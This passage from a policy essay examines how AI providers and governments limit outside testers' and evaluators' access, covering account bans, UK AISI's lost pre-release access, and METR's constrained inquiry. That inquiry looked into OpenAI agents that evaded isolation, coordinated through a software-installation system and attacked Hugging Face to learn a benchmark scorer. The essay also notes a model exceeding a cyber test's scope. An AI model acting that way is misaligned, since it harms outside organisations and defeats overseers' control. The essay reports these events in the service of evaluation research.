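Two other cases have similar timing. Tim Boucher, an artist in Canada, accidentally found a way around Midjourney's nudity filter while asking it for pictures of a "dystopian resort". The Daily Dot reports that an article about the flaw came out on 1 February and that Boucher says Midjourney permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours later. He wrote to the only email address the company offered, asking for a refund and for the images he had made for his books and art projects. He also requested his data and the reason for the ban under Canadian privacy law. He had received no answer when The Debrief published its story.

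The other artist, named Brown, had made fake photographs of politicians caught cheating on their partners, according to PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians* (2023). Midjourney had blocked some of his prompts but had never banned him. The images were months old when they appeared on Reddit, and Midjourney banned him within two days. Since he had kept his account for months after making them, publication probably led to the ban. The timing doesn't establish the company's motive, and a provider might reasonably want to stop realistic fakes of politicians.

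Midjourney has offered little in its defence. It told Brown he was blocked but gave no direct reason, and it did not respond to The Debrief's request for comment. Its terms suggest it might have argued in Southen's case that a user who sets out to produce infringing images is responsible for them.

### The Sora leak

OpenAI's best-known withdrawal of access involved testers it had invited. Several hundred artists had free early access to Sora, its then-unreleased video generator. On 26 November 2024, a group of them published working access to Sora's API on Hugging Face, along with an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". According to *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024), they complained that OpenAI had lured them into "art washing", meaning it used them to advertise Sora as a useful tool for artists, and that it controlled and approved all outputs.

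Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* reports that about 20 people were behind the protest and that OpenAI shut off early access to Sora after three hours. The group said OpenAI had promised them a role as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". Another artist in the programme said most participants did not share the group's view.

OpenAI said it had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". It defended the programme, saying that taking part was voluntary, that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool, and that the artists' work had helped it prioritise features and safeguards.

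This case is weak evidence that providers punish criticism. The protesters had given an unreleased product to anyone who wanted it, and almost any company would have stopped that, whatever the accompanying letter said. The case matters to testers because artists who had leaked nothing, and perhaps disagreed with the protest, also lost access. Quartz reports that OpenAI removed it for all the artists.

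### Losing the model but keeping the account

A researcher can keep an account in good standing and still become unable to do the work, probably most often because the provider retires the model version under study.

Suppose the linguist keeps her account and publishes a finding that the model complied with 12% of the Zulu requests. A year later, a team in Durban repeats the test and gets 3%. The provider may have fixed the problem or put a filter in front of the same model, or the first study may have been careless. If the original version is still available, the team can run the 600 requests on it and find out in an afternoon. Otherwise, nobody outside the company can settle the matter, and the linguist can't defend her result. For similar reasons, Longpre and colleagues say researchers need continual access to an unchanging model.

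In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers disclosed too little about which model version was running, and about the filters and other components around it, for others to reproduce research. A dated version name would only partly solve this, because a filter can change while the name stays the same. OpenAI promises to give advance notice if it discontinues a service and to refund any unused prepayment. Researchers can spend the refund on testing the next model, but they can't repeat their earlier tests on the discontinued one.

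Price rises reduce access more gradually. OpenAI gives individual subscribers at least 30 days' notice of an increase, while a research grant may fix its budget years ahead. If the price goes up by a third, a grant budgeted for 300 trials pays for only 225. As a rule of thumb, a study needs 3/p trials for a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs with probability p, so the rarest failure it has that chance of catching goes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 75. Free credits can help, but they come with conditions. When Anthropic donated credits to a US government programme for AI researchers, it excluded research on model safety, according to Harrington and Vermeulen.

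Researchers who buy access through another company are still subject to the provider's rules. Anthropic applies its policy to people who reach Claude through cloud companies, authorised resellers, or other firms' products built on Claude. Because a reseller has its own access to protect, the safe course is to drop a customer whose jailbreak tests might put that access at risk, and it may well do so sooner than Anthropic would.

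Getting access through unofficial routes is riskier. Anthropic bans services that resell Claude without permission, including those that run customers' requests through consumer subscriptions, so a researcher who saves money this way could lose access when Anthropic finds the service. OpenAI's 2025 agreement likewise barred business customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer), so a well-funded laboratory could not give one of its keys to an outside researcher.

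An employer can end access too. If someone opens an OpenAI account with a university email address, OpenAI may move it into the university's business account after giving notice. The university's administrator can then read what is in the account and restrict or remove the researcher's access. An administrator worried about breaking the contract might stop a red-teaming project that OpenAI had never noticed.

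### How much anyone knows about suspensions

The public record of suspensions is limited. Southen, Boucher and Brown described their own cases, and the providers' logs are not public. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most of the suspensions they knew about to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check what those researchers had done or how the companies explained the suspensions. Longpre's group also warns that its discussions with colleagues left out anyone who had decided against doing such research or never had access.

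Sources disagree on how often researchers lose their accounts. Stanford HAI, in a brief by several of the same researchers, says that AI companies "often" block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending people who report flaws. Harrington and Vermeulen thought enforcement rates seemed quite low. Both could be right if providers rarely enforce their terms but the terms alone stop a lot of research. The named cases show that suspensions happen and can follow publication within hours, but they can't be used to estimate how common suspensions are. The best-documented cases date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how providers treat researchers under the terms of late 2026.

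The figures that providers publish don't show how many good-faith researchers lose their accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. If one in ten thousand of those accounts belonged to a good-faith researcher, the total would be 145, many times the number of named cases, but at one in a million it would be only one or two.

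No provider is known to publish how many of the accounts it suspends belong to researchers. An exact count would be difficult, since a provider often learns that a user is a researcher only when the user complains. Providers could still publish how many appeals they receive from users who say they were doing research, and how many of those appeals they grant.

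## How evaluators and government institutes lose access

Invited testers seldom lose access the way the linguist did, because the provider knows who they are and has agreed to the tests. But their access can shrink even while their accounts stay open.

Suppose an evaluator has tested a company's last four models before release. Each time it had three weeks, a version with the safeguards off, and access to the model's reasoning. The company might release its fifth model without sharing it first. It might share the model but allow only four days, or allow three weeks but refuse to answer questions about training. Or the agreement might have covered only four models, and the company might not offer a new one.

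A provider can take any of these steps without breaking a contract, and the public may never hear of them. Non-renewal is especially hard to document because the agreements are usually confidential. The best-documented loss of access so far happened to a government institute.

### Britain's early access

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023. Leading AI companies have since let it test their models before release, but only voluntarily, as Stan notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

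By the summer of 2026, access to American models also depended on the US government. In June, it temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this in effect barred foreign users from both. White House officials saw "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). The US later restored access.

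In July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic needed government approval for the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

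### Anthropic's Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before and that only American vetting organisations received the model. METR, which is American, tested it.

Anthropic said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. The British Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

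An institute that missed the early test can open an ordinary account once the model goes on general sale. By then the public has the model too, and the institute has to work with the safeguards on. UK AISI could not do even this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered the model only to approved partners.

At first this looked like the company's own choice. According to Kelly, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. A recent incident might have made the company reluctant to hand over its next model. On 4 August, UK AISI had reported that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cyber test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice.

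But Anthropic's explanation was about who could have the model, not how the institute ran its tests. If the White House was still approving the partner list in September, Anthropic may not have been free to add a British body to it.

### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to Stan, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

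A senior US official gave two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

The first reason is serious. A model that can break into a hardened network threatens anyone who has not yet fixed their own, and a government may reasonably want its agencies to prepare before more people get the model. It is less clear why a close ally's testing institute should count as a risk.

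The second reason doesn't fit well with what had happened three weeks earlier. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it at the start of September. The US may have finished its own tests of that model first. If it hadn't, the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

The timing of the request is also uncertain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had launched the model on 1 September, so it may have received an earlier request or anticipated what the US government wanted. If it anticipated the request, the institute lost access before anyone had formally asked Anthropic to restrict it.

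On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that UK AISI would not get to test these models either.

The institute's public response was mild. De Zoete confirmed in September that the institute had not received Anthropic's newest model, but described the institute's relations with all the leading developers as strong (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*).

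### The reversal and access since

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher writes that the reversal followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Butcher describes the institute's access as reinstated. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), is more cautious, reporting that American developers are free to give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. On that reading, each company could again grant or refuse the institute access, as it could before the summer.

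OpenAI did grant it. In November, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and with its cyber safeguards off.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. On 23 October, the company and the institute published companion reports on the Mythos 5 incident, so they were still working together. But that work concerned an older model, and neither Butcher nor the Reuters account gives a date for Anthropic handing over Mythos 5.1.

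Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the report of the reversal. That is a short interruption by government standards, but the two companies launched at least four affected models in that time. A missed pre-release test can't be made up later. If UK AISI had received Opus 5.5 in mid-October and found a serious flaw, customers would already have had the model for three weeks.

### Why a promise from the provider would not have been enough

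Suppose Anthropic had promised in 2025 to give UK AISI every new model two weeks before release. The promise would have protected the institute's access if Anthropic had lost interest in outside testing or disliked the institute's findings. It would not have helped in June, when export restrictions on foreign users would have made it unlawful for Anthropic to keep the promise.

September is a harder case, because the White House made a request. Anthropic could in principle have refused and kept its promise, but according to CNBC's sources, it already needed the administration's approval for its list of partners, so refusing might have put its other arrangements at risk. A written promise would not have removed that pressure, though it would have made complying more embarrassing and perhaps given Anthropic something to cite in negotiations.

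To be secure against this kind of loss, the institute would also have needed a commitment from the US government. Access could still have been conditional. The reported request included the condition that US tests come first, but the published accounts mention no deadline. If the US tests had been limited to, say, ten days, the institute would have known when its own could start.

Britain got its access back because it had a minister who could lobby Washington. A private evaluator outside the United States would have had to rely on the provider, which was under the same pressure, or on its own government. An American evaluator is safer from restrictions on foreigners, as METR's access to Mythos 5.1 shows, but the provider can still limit its work in other ways.

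### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is an example of narrow limits on time and scope. In July 2026, the company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat.

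OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software. They attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The company then announced that METR would assess the models' behaviour.

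According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. They planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days.

The extra visits changed the findings. For the first two, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could use that sample to describe the attack, but not to tell how many agents stayed out of it. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

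With the larger set, METR could estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 had joined the attack. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined it.

On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was part of some agents' names, usually those of agents that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They had taken it for a stage of some larger project, and a report based on the first four days would probably have included that mistake.

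Three people could not read the material themselves in six days, because most transcripts were extremely long and many ran to millions of tokens. They used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR says the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

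OpenAI's help was essential here too. Its cyber filters got in the way of the analysis until the company gave the investigators a version without them. It also raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and supplied the roughly $400,000 of usage they needed, which was the only payment METR took.

### What the investigators could not examine

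OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July. The difference matters little, because nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed came from 7 July or later.

The dates left out important events. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

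The agreement also confined the investigators to seven questions. Six were close to ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added one about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. Three other topics from METR's proposal fell outside the agreement:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
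- how the behaviour arose in training, and how OpenAI could correct it

The first of these soon became pressing. About five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Readers could not have learned from METR's report whether to expect this.

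The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. They could read its output from July, but they couldn't rerun the scenario with one detail changed to see whether the model would behave differently.

### The criticism and OpenAI's answer

Nolan reports that critics faulted OpenAI for giving METR too little time and access. She adds that OpenAI later dismissed three researchers, including its technical contact for the investigation.

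Commenters on the LessWrong forum, where METR also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, made similar points. One considered it unacceptable to analyse the transcripts with a model that had taken part in the misbehaviour, because the method would fail if the models really were conspiring. Another found the limits surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their access was insufficient.

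According to METR, OpenAI gave reasons for particular limits. It said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the software-installation system that day, and 13 July as the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigators' remit. OpenAI also said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

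These explanations are reasonable for a study of the attack on Hugging Face alone, but they do not explain why OpenAI wanted such a narrow study or why it first planned for two days. The company was still investigating the incident and its staff were unusually busy, so it may have underestimated the work. METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent and says that OpenAI was forthcoming with data and answers. Still, the investigators got their last four days because OpenAI chose to offer them. Without those days, METR could have reported that its dataset was incomplete but could not have completed it.

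### Short testing windows

Tests before release are often short as well. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in 2026. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1.

These figures show that short windows are common, but they are weak evidence that windows are getting shorter. They come from different testers, companies and models, and a window may be short because the tester was busy or needed no more time. Showing that a provider had cut testing time would require comparing successive windows it gave the same tester for similar work. Confidential agreements make that data hard to collect.

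The practical effect of a short window is easier to estimate. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on the Zero Energy cyber range took 42.6 hours. A tester could fit two such runs, one after the other, into four days (96 hours), or seven into ten business days if those are counted as two full weeks.

Running many copies at once gives the tester a larger sample, but no more chances to learn from one run before starting the next. A tester who can do only two consecutive runs has one chance to make changes between them. If the first run reveals a mistake in the test itself, the tester has to use the second run to correct it.

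Faster models ease the problem somewhat. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so testers could fit six consecutive runs into four days. But people still have to read the results, and as models become able to work longer, testers will want to give them longer tasks.

### The cases compared

Anthropic dropped a planned check of its computing power from METR's eleven-week study at the company. METR kept its access but could no longer investigate one of its questions.

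| Case | Who decided | Notice | What testers lost | What came back, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | US government | None reported | Foreign users' access to both models | Access, when the US lifted the restrictions |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic, possibly under government pressure | None reported | UK AISI's test before release | The US dropped its objection in October; no reported date for a handover |
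| New OpenAI and Anthropic models, September 2026 | White House, with at least Anthropic apparently complying | None reported; the press revealed the request | UK AISI's early access until US tests were done | Permission to share, after British lobbying; OpenAI shared a model in November |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Limits agreed on the day work began | Wider dates and questions, and use of the main model | Four more days and more data, at OpenAI's invitation; the other limits stayed |
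| METR's study at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Change came midway through | A planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power | No reported restoration |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Anthropic | None reported | Time: UK AISI had less than a week | No reported extension |

Testers may have had warning even where "None reported" appears, because companies and institutes talk privately. UK AISI, for example, may have known about Mythos 5.1 well before the newspapers did. But the published accounts mention no required notice period and no body to which a tester could appeal. When testers regained access, it was because the government or company that had limited it changed its mind.

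## How the threat of losing access affects testing

A provider can influence what testers write about its current model without threatening anyone. Testers know that the provider could deny them access to its next model, perhaps without giving a reason, so they have an incentive to soften or omit unfavourable findings. Brundage and colleagues describe this implicit pressure but name no case in which an evaluator gave in to it. Their group includes staff of METR and Apollo Research, which depend on such access.

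### A simple model of the decision to publish

Let b be the benefit to a tester of publishing an unfavourable finding, p the added chance that publishing will cost the tester access, and L the value of that access. The tester gains by publishing if

b > pL

The threat of losing access matters only to the extent that publishing makes the loss more likely. If the provider was going to end the arrangement anyway, the tester loses nothing by publishing. All three numbers are the tester's own estimates, so a mistaken fear of losing access has the same effect as a justified one.

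Suppose an evaluator has b = 10 and L = 100, where L is the value of everything it hopes to learn from the provider's next few models. It will publish if it thinks p is below 10%. If p is 5%, the expected loss is 5, which is less than b, but if p is 15%, the expected loss is 15 and the evaluator does better not to publish.

It does better still to publish something milder, if a mild report keeps most of the benefit and annoys the provider much less:

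| Choice | Benefit | Added chance of losing access | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | 10 | 15% | 15 | −5 |
| Publish a softened version | 6 | 2% | 2 | +4 |
| Leave the finding out | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

On these numbers, outright suppression would be rarer than softening. Softening is also harder to detect, because every sentence in a softened report may be true.

L depends on what else the tester uses the access for. If the linguist values her follow-up work in Zulu at 20 and her court records at 60, she stands to lose 80, though only a quarter of that relates to testing. L also depends on how many providers a tester works with. An evaluator that divides its work equally among four providers risks a quarter of it by upsetting one. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), one measure under discussion would stop evaluators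 from working at another company while embedded at one. That might protect trade secrets, but those evaluators would also lose more if the company withdrew their access.

Independent funding does not bring L down to zero. METR lives on donations, but no donor could replace the access that AI companies supply.

Concern for reputation counters some of the pressure to soften reports. An evaluator caught softening its reports loses readers' trust, and a provider that drops a well-known evaluator after a critical report can expect journalists to ask why. Reputation protects a doctoral student much less than it protects an established evaluator such as METR.

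### How softening distorts the public record

If 20 of 100 evaluations reveal a serious flaw, but evaluators make 8 of those flaws sound minor, readers will count 12 serious flaws. Of the 88 reports that look reassuring, 8 (about 9%) will conceal a serious flaw.

If readers knew that evaluators softened 40% of serious findings, they could correct the count by dividing the 12 reported by 0.6. But nobody publishes that rate, and evaluators may not know their own, since toning down a paragraph can feel like ordinary caution.

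Adding evaluators helps only if they decide independently whether to soften their findings. If five independent evaluators find the same flaw and each has a 40% chance of softening the report of it, the chance that all five do so is about 1% (0.4⁵). If all five fear the same provider for the same reason, that chance could be close to 40%.

Testers probably don't withhold findings at random. Under the model, they would first drop those that embarrass the provider but matter little to the overall conclusion (high p, low b). An evaluator that discovered an AI model helping people build weapons would probably publish even if it lost access as a result. Testers' reports may therefore reach fairly reliable main conclusions but omit some of the embarrassing details behind them.

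### Self-censorship by evaluators

The most direct evidence comes from METR's account of its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which it studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgements. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety.

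The model predicts these omissions, but a careful editor with no stake in access would also cut a weak, marginal claim. The missing comparisons are harder to explain as good editing, because customers and regulators would have wanted them. Still, differences in what each company supplied could have made the comparisons unreliable. METR's account shows that relationships influenced the report, but not how much METR would have added if its access had been guaranteed.

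METR also let companies leave the exercise silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, but readers cannot tell whether any others took part and left. A reader of METR's summary commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

Red teamers sometimes stay silent for reasons other than self-censorship. METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, so its silence about those tests isn't evidence that it feared losing access.

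There is also some evidence that criticizing a provider need not harm an evaluator much. In May 2026 METR pointed out serious weaknesses in Anthropic's staff survey, and in August the company let it begin an eleven-week study. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and Anthropic was under public pressure to work with outsiders, so a small firm might reasonably estimate a higher p for itself.

### Avoiding risky topics

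Avoiding a dangerous subject is even harder to detect than softening a finding, because the tester has no finding to report. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have an incentive to study milder attacks rather than the most offensive or dangerous ones, such as by testing text instead of images or a model's use of tools. Many wait until someone else has tried a kind of test, then do only what that person did. Those who find something serious may share it only with close contacts, which delays public disclosure and makes the work harder to reproduce.

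The risk of losing access may also affect which models researchers test. In early 2024, Longpre's group found that most red teaming of this kind focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and attack without risking an account. Researchers may have chosen Llama to avoid that risk, but it was also free and allowed white-box tests. They tested OpenAI's models despite the risk, perhaps because so many people used them and OpenAI seldom enforced its rules.

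All this came from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, who did not count abandoned projects. They were also arguing for a safe harbor, so they may have been quicker to notice experiences that supported one. But they did not hear from people who were too afraid to start testing at all, which would make the problem look smaller than it was. Nobody can tell which bias was larger. Better evidence has been slow to appear, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) still cites this paper for the risk that researchers lose access.

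Criminals have less reason than researchers to fear losing access. Someone who uses a stolen credit card and has no research on the account loses little when the provider closes it. The Knight First Amendment Institute summary of the safe harbor proposal warns that, as a result, honest researchers avoid studying the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

### Choosing friendly testers

A provider can get gentler reports by choosing lenient evaluators, even if no evaluator changes its behaviour. Suppose half of the available evaluators report every serious flaw they find and the other, more lenient half report only 50%. Readers would learn of 75% of the flaws found if providers chose evaluators at random, but 50% if they chose only lenient ones, even though every evaluator wrote exactly what it believed. A guarantee against retaliation would not help, because providers would never have given the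 stricter evaluators access.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays for it and what the public sees. Longpre and colleagues found a strong impression among independent researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Applicants without such contacts might hear nothing back. They acknowledge that this may have been partly due to a backlog, since companies had assigned few people to read applications.

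Personal ties make it hard to tell which evaluators are friendly to AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the top companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation (after the investigation ended, METR told Axios). An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. People in the industry replied that the field has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to the work.

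*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also calls it impractical to exclude everyone with past connections to a developer, because too few people have the expertise. Rotating evaluators would weaken their ties to the developer, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

None of this shows that providers deliberately pick lenient testers. METR has published findings unfavourable to providers that gave it access, and they have invited it back. To test for favouritism, someone would need to know which evaluators had been refused access, and providers do not publish that list.

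### What happened to social media research

Researchers who study social media have faced the threat of losing access for longer. Facebook's dispute with New York University is the closest parallel to an AI provider banning a red teamer's account. The university's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, so that researchers could see how advertisers targeted voters. Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020 and disabled the researchers' accounts on 3 August 2021.

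Facebook said the extension broke its rules and put users' privacy at risk, and it cited an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Two days later a commission official wrote that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, said the suspension also stopped the work of more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project but had no part in the dispute.

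Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Researchers and journalists had used the tool to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. They now had to apply for access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library, and most news organisations did not qualify. Since Meta closed CrowdTangle to everyone, a promise not to punish good-faith researchers would not have preserved their access.

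The best figures on how losing access affects research concern X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 it ended free access to its data and offered large users packages starting at $42,000 a month. That September the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to platform data, surveyed 167 researchers. They reported that 30 projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to other platforms, while 47 continued. A majority feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of data. In July it had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had criticised it.

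According to the headline of an Ars Technica article from that November, which Longpre and colleagues cite, more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear of a lawsuit. The coalition's survey supports a weaker claim. It counted 104 projects, not people, and many of those projects may have stopped because the data had become too expensive. Researchers also chose whether to respond, so the proportions may not hold for everyone who studied X. Still, the coalition did ask researchers what they had given up, and no comparable survey of AI testers seems to exist.

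AI providers have more control than the platforms did, as Longpre's group points out. People need an account to use most leading models, and the answers are private. Researchers banned from Facebook can still ask volunteers what they see, or read public posts. Platform researchers in the European Union have since gained a legal right to some data. But AI testers can download some models, an alternative that Facebook's critics lacked.

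### Why providers want to keep the power to withdraw access

Providers can have legitimate reasons to cut off a tester. A malicious user can claim to be doing research, and a tester can leak a login or a confidential document. A rival can train its own model on the provider's model's answers, which is known as distillation. Trade secrets are a particular worry with embedded evaluators. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that these evaluators could take the secrets to a competitor.

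These reasons justify different actions. A useful way to distinguish them is to ask what could go wrong if the provider gave a tester ten days' notice and let someone review the decision before it took effect.

Giving notice before cutting off access could allow a great deal of harm in cases of misuse. Someone halfway through writing malware could finish it, and an attacker would have a reason to hurry. The provider has to be able to act within minutes, but it doesn't always have to close the account. If a linguist's questions about explosives set off an alarm, the provider could block that subject and let her keep labelling court records while a reviewer looked at the study. If an account is being used for a break-in, the provider should stop all access immediately and review the case afterwards.

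Giving every user advance notice would also be unworkable. Anthropic banned an average of nearly 8,000 accounts a day in the second half of 2025, and no company could hear from that many users first. A company could hear from researchers who had identified themselves and described their tests beforehand, because there would be far fewer of them.

A leaked login needs a quick response. When artists testing Sora shared their access in protest, OpenAI may not have known at first whose login had leaked, so it was reasonable to pause everyone's access. Once it knew, it had less reason to keep out the other artists. Separate logins for each tester would make it easier to cut off only the tester responsible.

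Distillation usually takes many answers, so a provider can slow the account down and investigate. A limit low enough to hinder a rival's distillation might also interrupt a tester's automated search for jailbreaks, but the tester could finish the work if the investigation cleared them. Slowing the account would not stop an evaluator with direct access to the weights, who might copy the whole model at once, so in that case the provider needs to prevent copying.

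Suspension does least to protect trade secrets, because it only stops an evaluator from learning more. A confidentiality agreement and a chance to check the report for secrets would protect the company better, and neither requires withdrawing access.

What counts as a secret is still disputed. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property. Kalkar and colleagues find no tested consensus on how much to protect companies' secrets. Companies would refuse access if they had too little protection, but they could suppress findings if they had too much.

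The companies have since defended their use of this control, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose large cuts. Anthropic's distinction is understandable, but new firms also have the least reputation to protect them if they object.

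None of these emergencies applies when a provider decides whether to give an evaluator the next model, which is the decision that matters most to evaluators. A provider may have good reasons for dropping an evaluator that was careless with security or did poor work. It could explain those reasons weeks in advance and let someone outside the company examine them, at almost no risk to security. The main objection is that providers might invite fewer evaluators if dropping them were hard, and would probably be most reluctant to invite ones they did not already know.

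## What current law protects

Existing law gives outside testers some protection from lawsuits and prosecution, but does very little to stop a provider from withdrawing their access. The linguist who tested a chatbot in Zulu could face no legal liability and still lose her account. Most of the relevant law is American because most of the leading providers are American.

### Contract

The linguist accepted a contract when she signed up. If the provider closes her account, she can sue, but she has to show that it broke one of its own terms, which is hard when those terms are as broad as OpenAI's. The provider could also point out that she broke the contract first by trying to get past its safety measures.

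Her best argument would rest on the duty of good faith and fair dealing, which US courts read into every contract. A company may not use its discretion under a contract to deprive the other side of what the contract promised. A court might be suspicious if the provider ignored her jailbreaks for two years, then enforced the rule the day after she published. But California courts, which matter because several of the largest AI companies are based there, generally won't use this duty to forbid what the contract expressly allows.

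Banned social media users have made similar claims with little success. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by a journalist whom Twitter had banned. The court relied on Twitter's terms, which let the company suspend accounts for any reason or none, and on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for their decisions about what other people post. An AI provider might have a weaker defence under Section 230, since its own model writes the answers, but it could still rely on its terms.

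A free-speech claim would probably fail too. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and a federal appeals court rejected a claim against YouTube for that reason in 2020.

Even if the linguist won, the court would probably award her money rather than restore her account. Courts seldom order a company to keep serving a customer it no longer wants, and OpenAI's cap on its liability would keep the award small.

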